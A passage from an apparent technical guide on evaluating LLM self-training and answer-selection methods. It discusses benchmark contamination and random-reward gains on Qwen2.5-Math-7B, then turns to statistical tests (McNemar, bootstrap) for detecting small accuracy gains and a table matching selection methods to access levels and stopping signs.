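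**Contamination and random rewards.** A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. This became a serious concern for self-training after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several different rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and rewarding the majority answer raised it by 27.1. But rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4. The majority reward beat the random control by only about six points, so only that part of its gain is evidence that the votes carried useful information.

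Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without, and training with any of the rewards made code more common. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so behaviour that is already common can increase more.

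Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination. They showed the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards helped and random ones gave no reliable gain. These results are good evidence of memorisation on MATH-500, but long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways, so the arithmetic experiment does not exclude other causes.

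Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that contamination cannot fully explain such gains. They argue that clipping makes a model more confident without giving it a useful signal. They cite a conflicting study in which random rewards did not reliably help. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers and links those layers to memorised answers, but it treats any question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

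A tester can check self-training without settling this dispute, by running the same training with random rewards and repeating the experiment on a model from another family. Prompts should be private or newer than the model. For older prompts, the truncation test is easy to run, but the cut should not come too late in the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after its training, when it was shown 80% of each problem, presumably because the endings were easy to guess. It completed none when shown 60%.

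The prompt also needs a control. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training.

### How small a gain the test can detect

If a method answers a share $p$ of $M$ prompts correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. At 60% accuracy, this is 3.5 points with 200 prompts and 0.7 points with 5,000. The difference between two separate measurements on 5,000 prompts each has a standard error of about one point, so such a comparison can't establish a gain of less than one point.

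A paired test can, because it runs both methods on the same prompts and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the new method gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one does. McNemar's test uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that on 5,000 prompts $b$ is 120 and $c$ is 80. The gain is only 0.8 points, but $z$ is 2.8, which would happen about once in 200 tests if the methods were equally good.

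With 200 prompts, even a paired test detects only large gains. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20 of those prompts, an exact test reaches the usual 5% threshold only when the split is at least 15 to 5, which is an accuracy gain of five percentage points.

More responses per prompt are a poor substitute for more prompts, because prompts differ in difficulty. With $n$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the standard error of single-response accuracy is

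$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}\cdot\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. With that value, and again assuming 60% accuracy, drawing 64 responses instead of one to each of 200 prompts lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.4. Drawing one response to each of 400 prompts gives the same standard error with 400 responses instead of 12,800. Estimating coverage and the modal-hit rate still requires many responses per prompt.

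When the result for each prompt is an average over many random sets, a bootstrap can replace McNemar's test. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, and recomputes the difference between the methods, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval. Among ten scores, one will probably look good by luck, so half the prompts should be used to choose the score, its settings and $N$, and the other half for the final comparison.

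### Choosing a method and a reason to stop

The method that suits the task and needs the least compute should be tested first, because more compute-intensive methods often add little. In tests by Talwar and colleagues, sharpening worked best when the model was already reasonably good at the task. Combining methods requires a new test. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that power sampling can remove the variety that a later vote depends on, even when the model can still produce correct answers.

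The budgets in the table are starting points, which the curve of accuracy against $N$ should then correct.

| Access | Kind of answer | Budget per question | Method to try | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Number, letter or short string | 5 to 40 responses | Majority voting, with early stopping to save tokens | Accuracy falls as votes are added, or the vote does not beat greedy decoding |
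| Samples and a way to run code | Program | Dozens of programs | Functional majority voting | Wrong programs outnumber right ones and agree on their outputs |
| Samples and a second prompt | Free-form text | About 8 responses | Universal self-consistency | The choice is no better than a random one, or depends on the order of the candidates |
| Samples and a second prompt | Hard to find but easy to check | Hundreds of checks | Repeated self-grading, then direct comparison of the leaders | A plain vote with the same number of tokens does as well |
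| Probabilities of sampled tokens | Number, letter or short string | 10 or more responses | Confidence-weighted voting | Right responses outscore wrong ones on the same prompt only about half the time, or length ranks them as well |
| Full next-token distributions | Free-form text or program | 8 to 64 responses | Self-certainty | The choice is no better than a random readable response |
| Model weights | Any that can be marked right or wrong | Several times the cost of one response | A low temperature, then power sampling | Wrong responses have the higher average log-probability among the sharpened samples |
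| Model weights and hardware for training | Any that can be marked right or wrong | High once, then one response | Training on the model's own selections | Accuracy on held-out prompts falls while agreement rises, or random rewards do as well |
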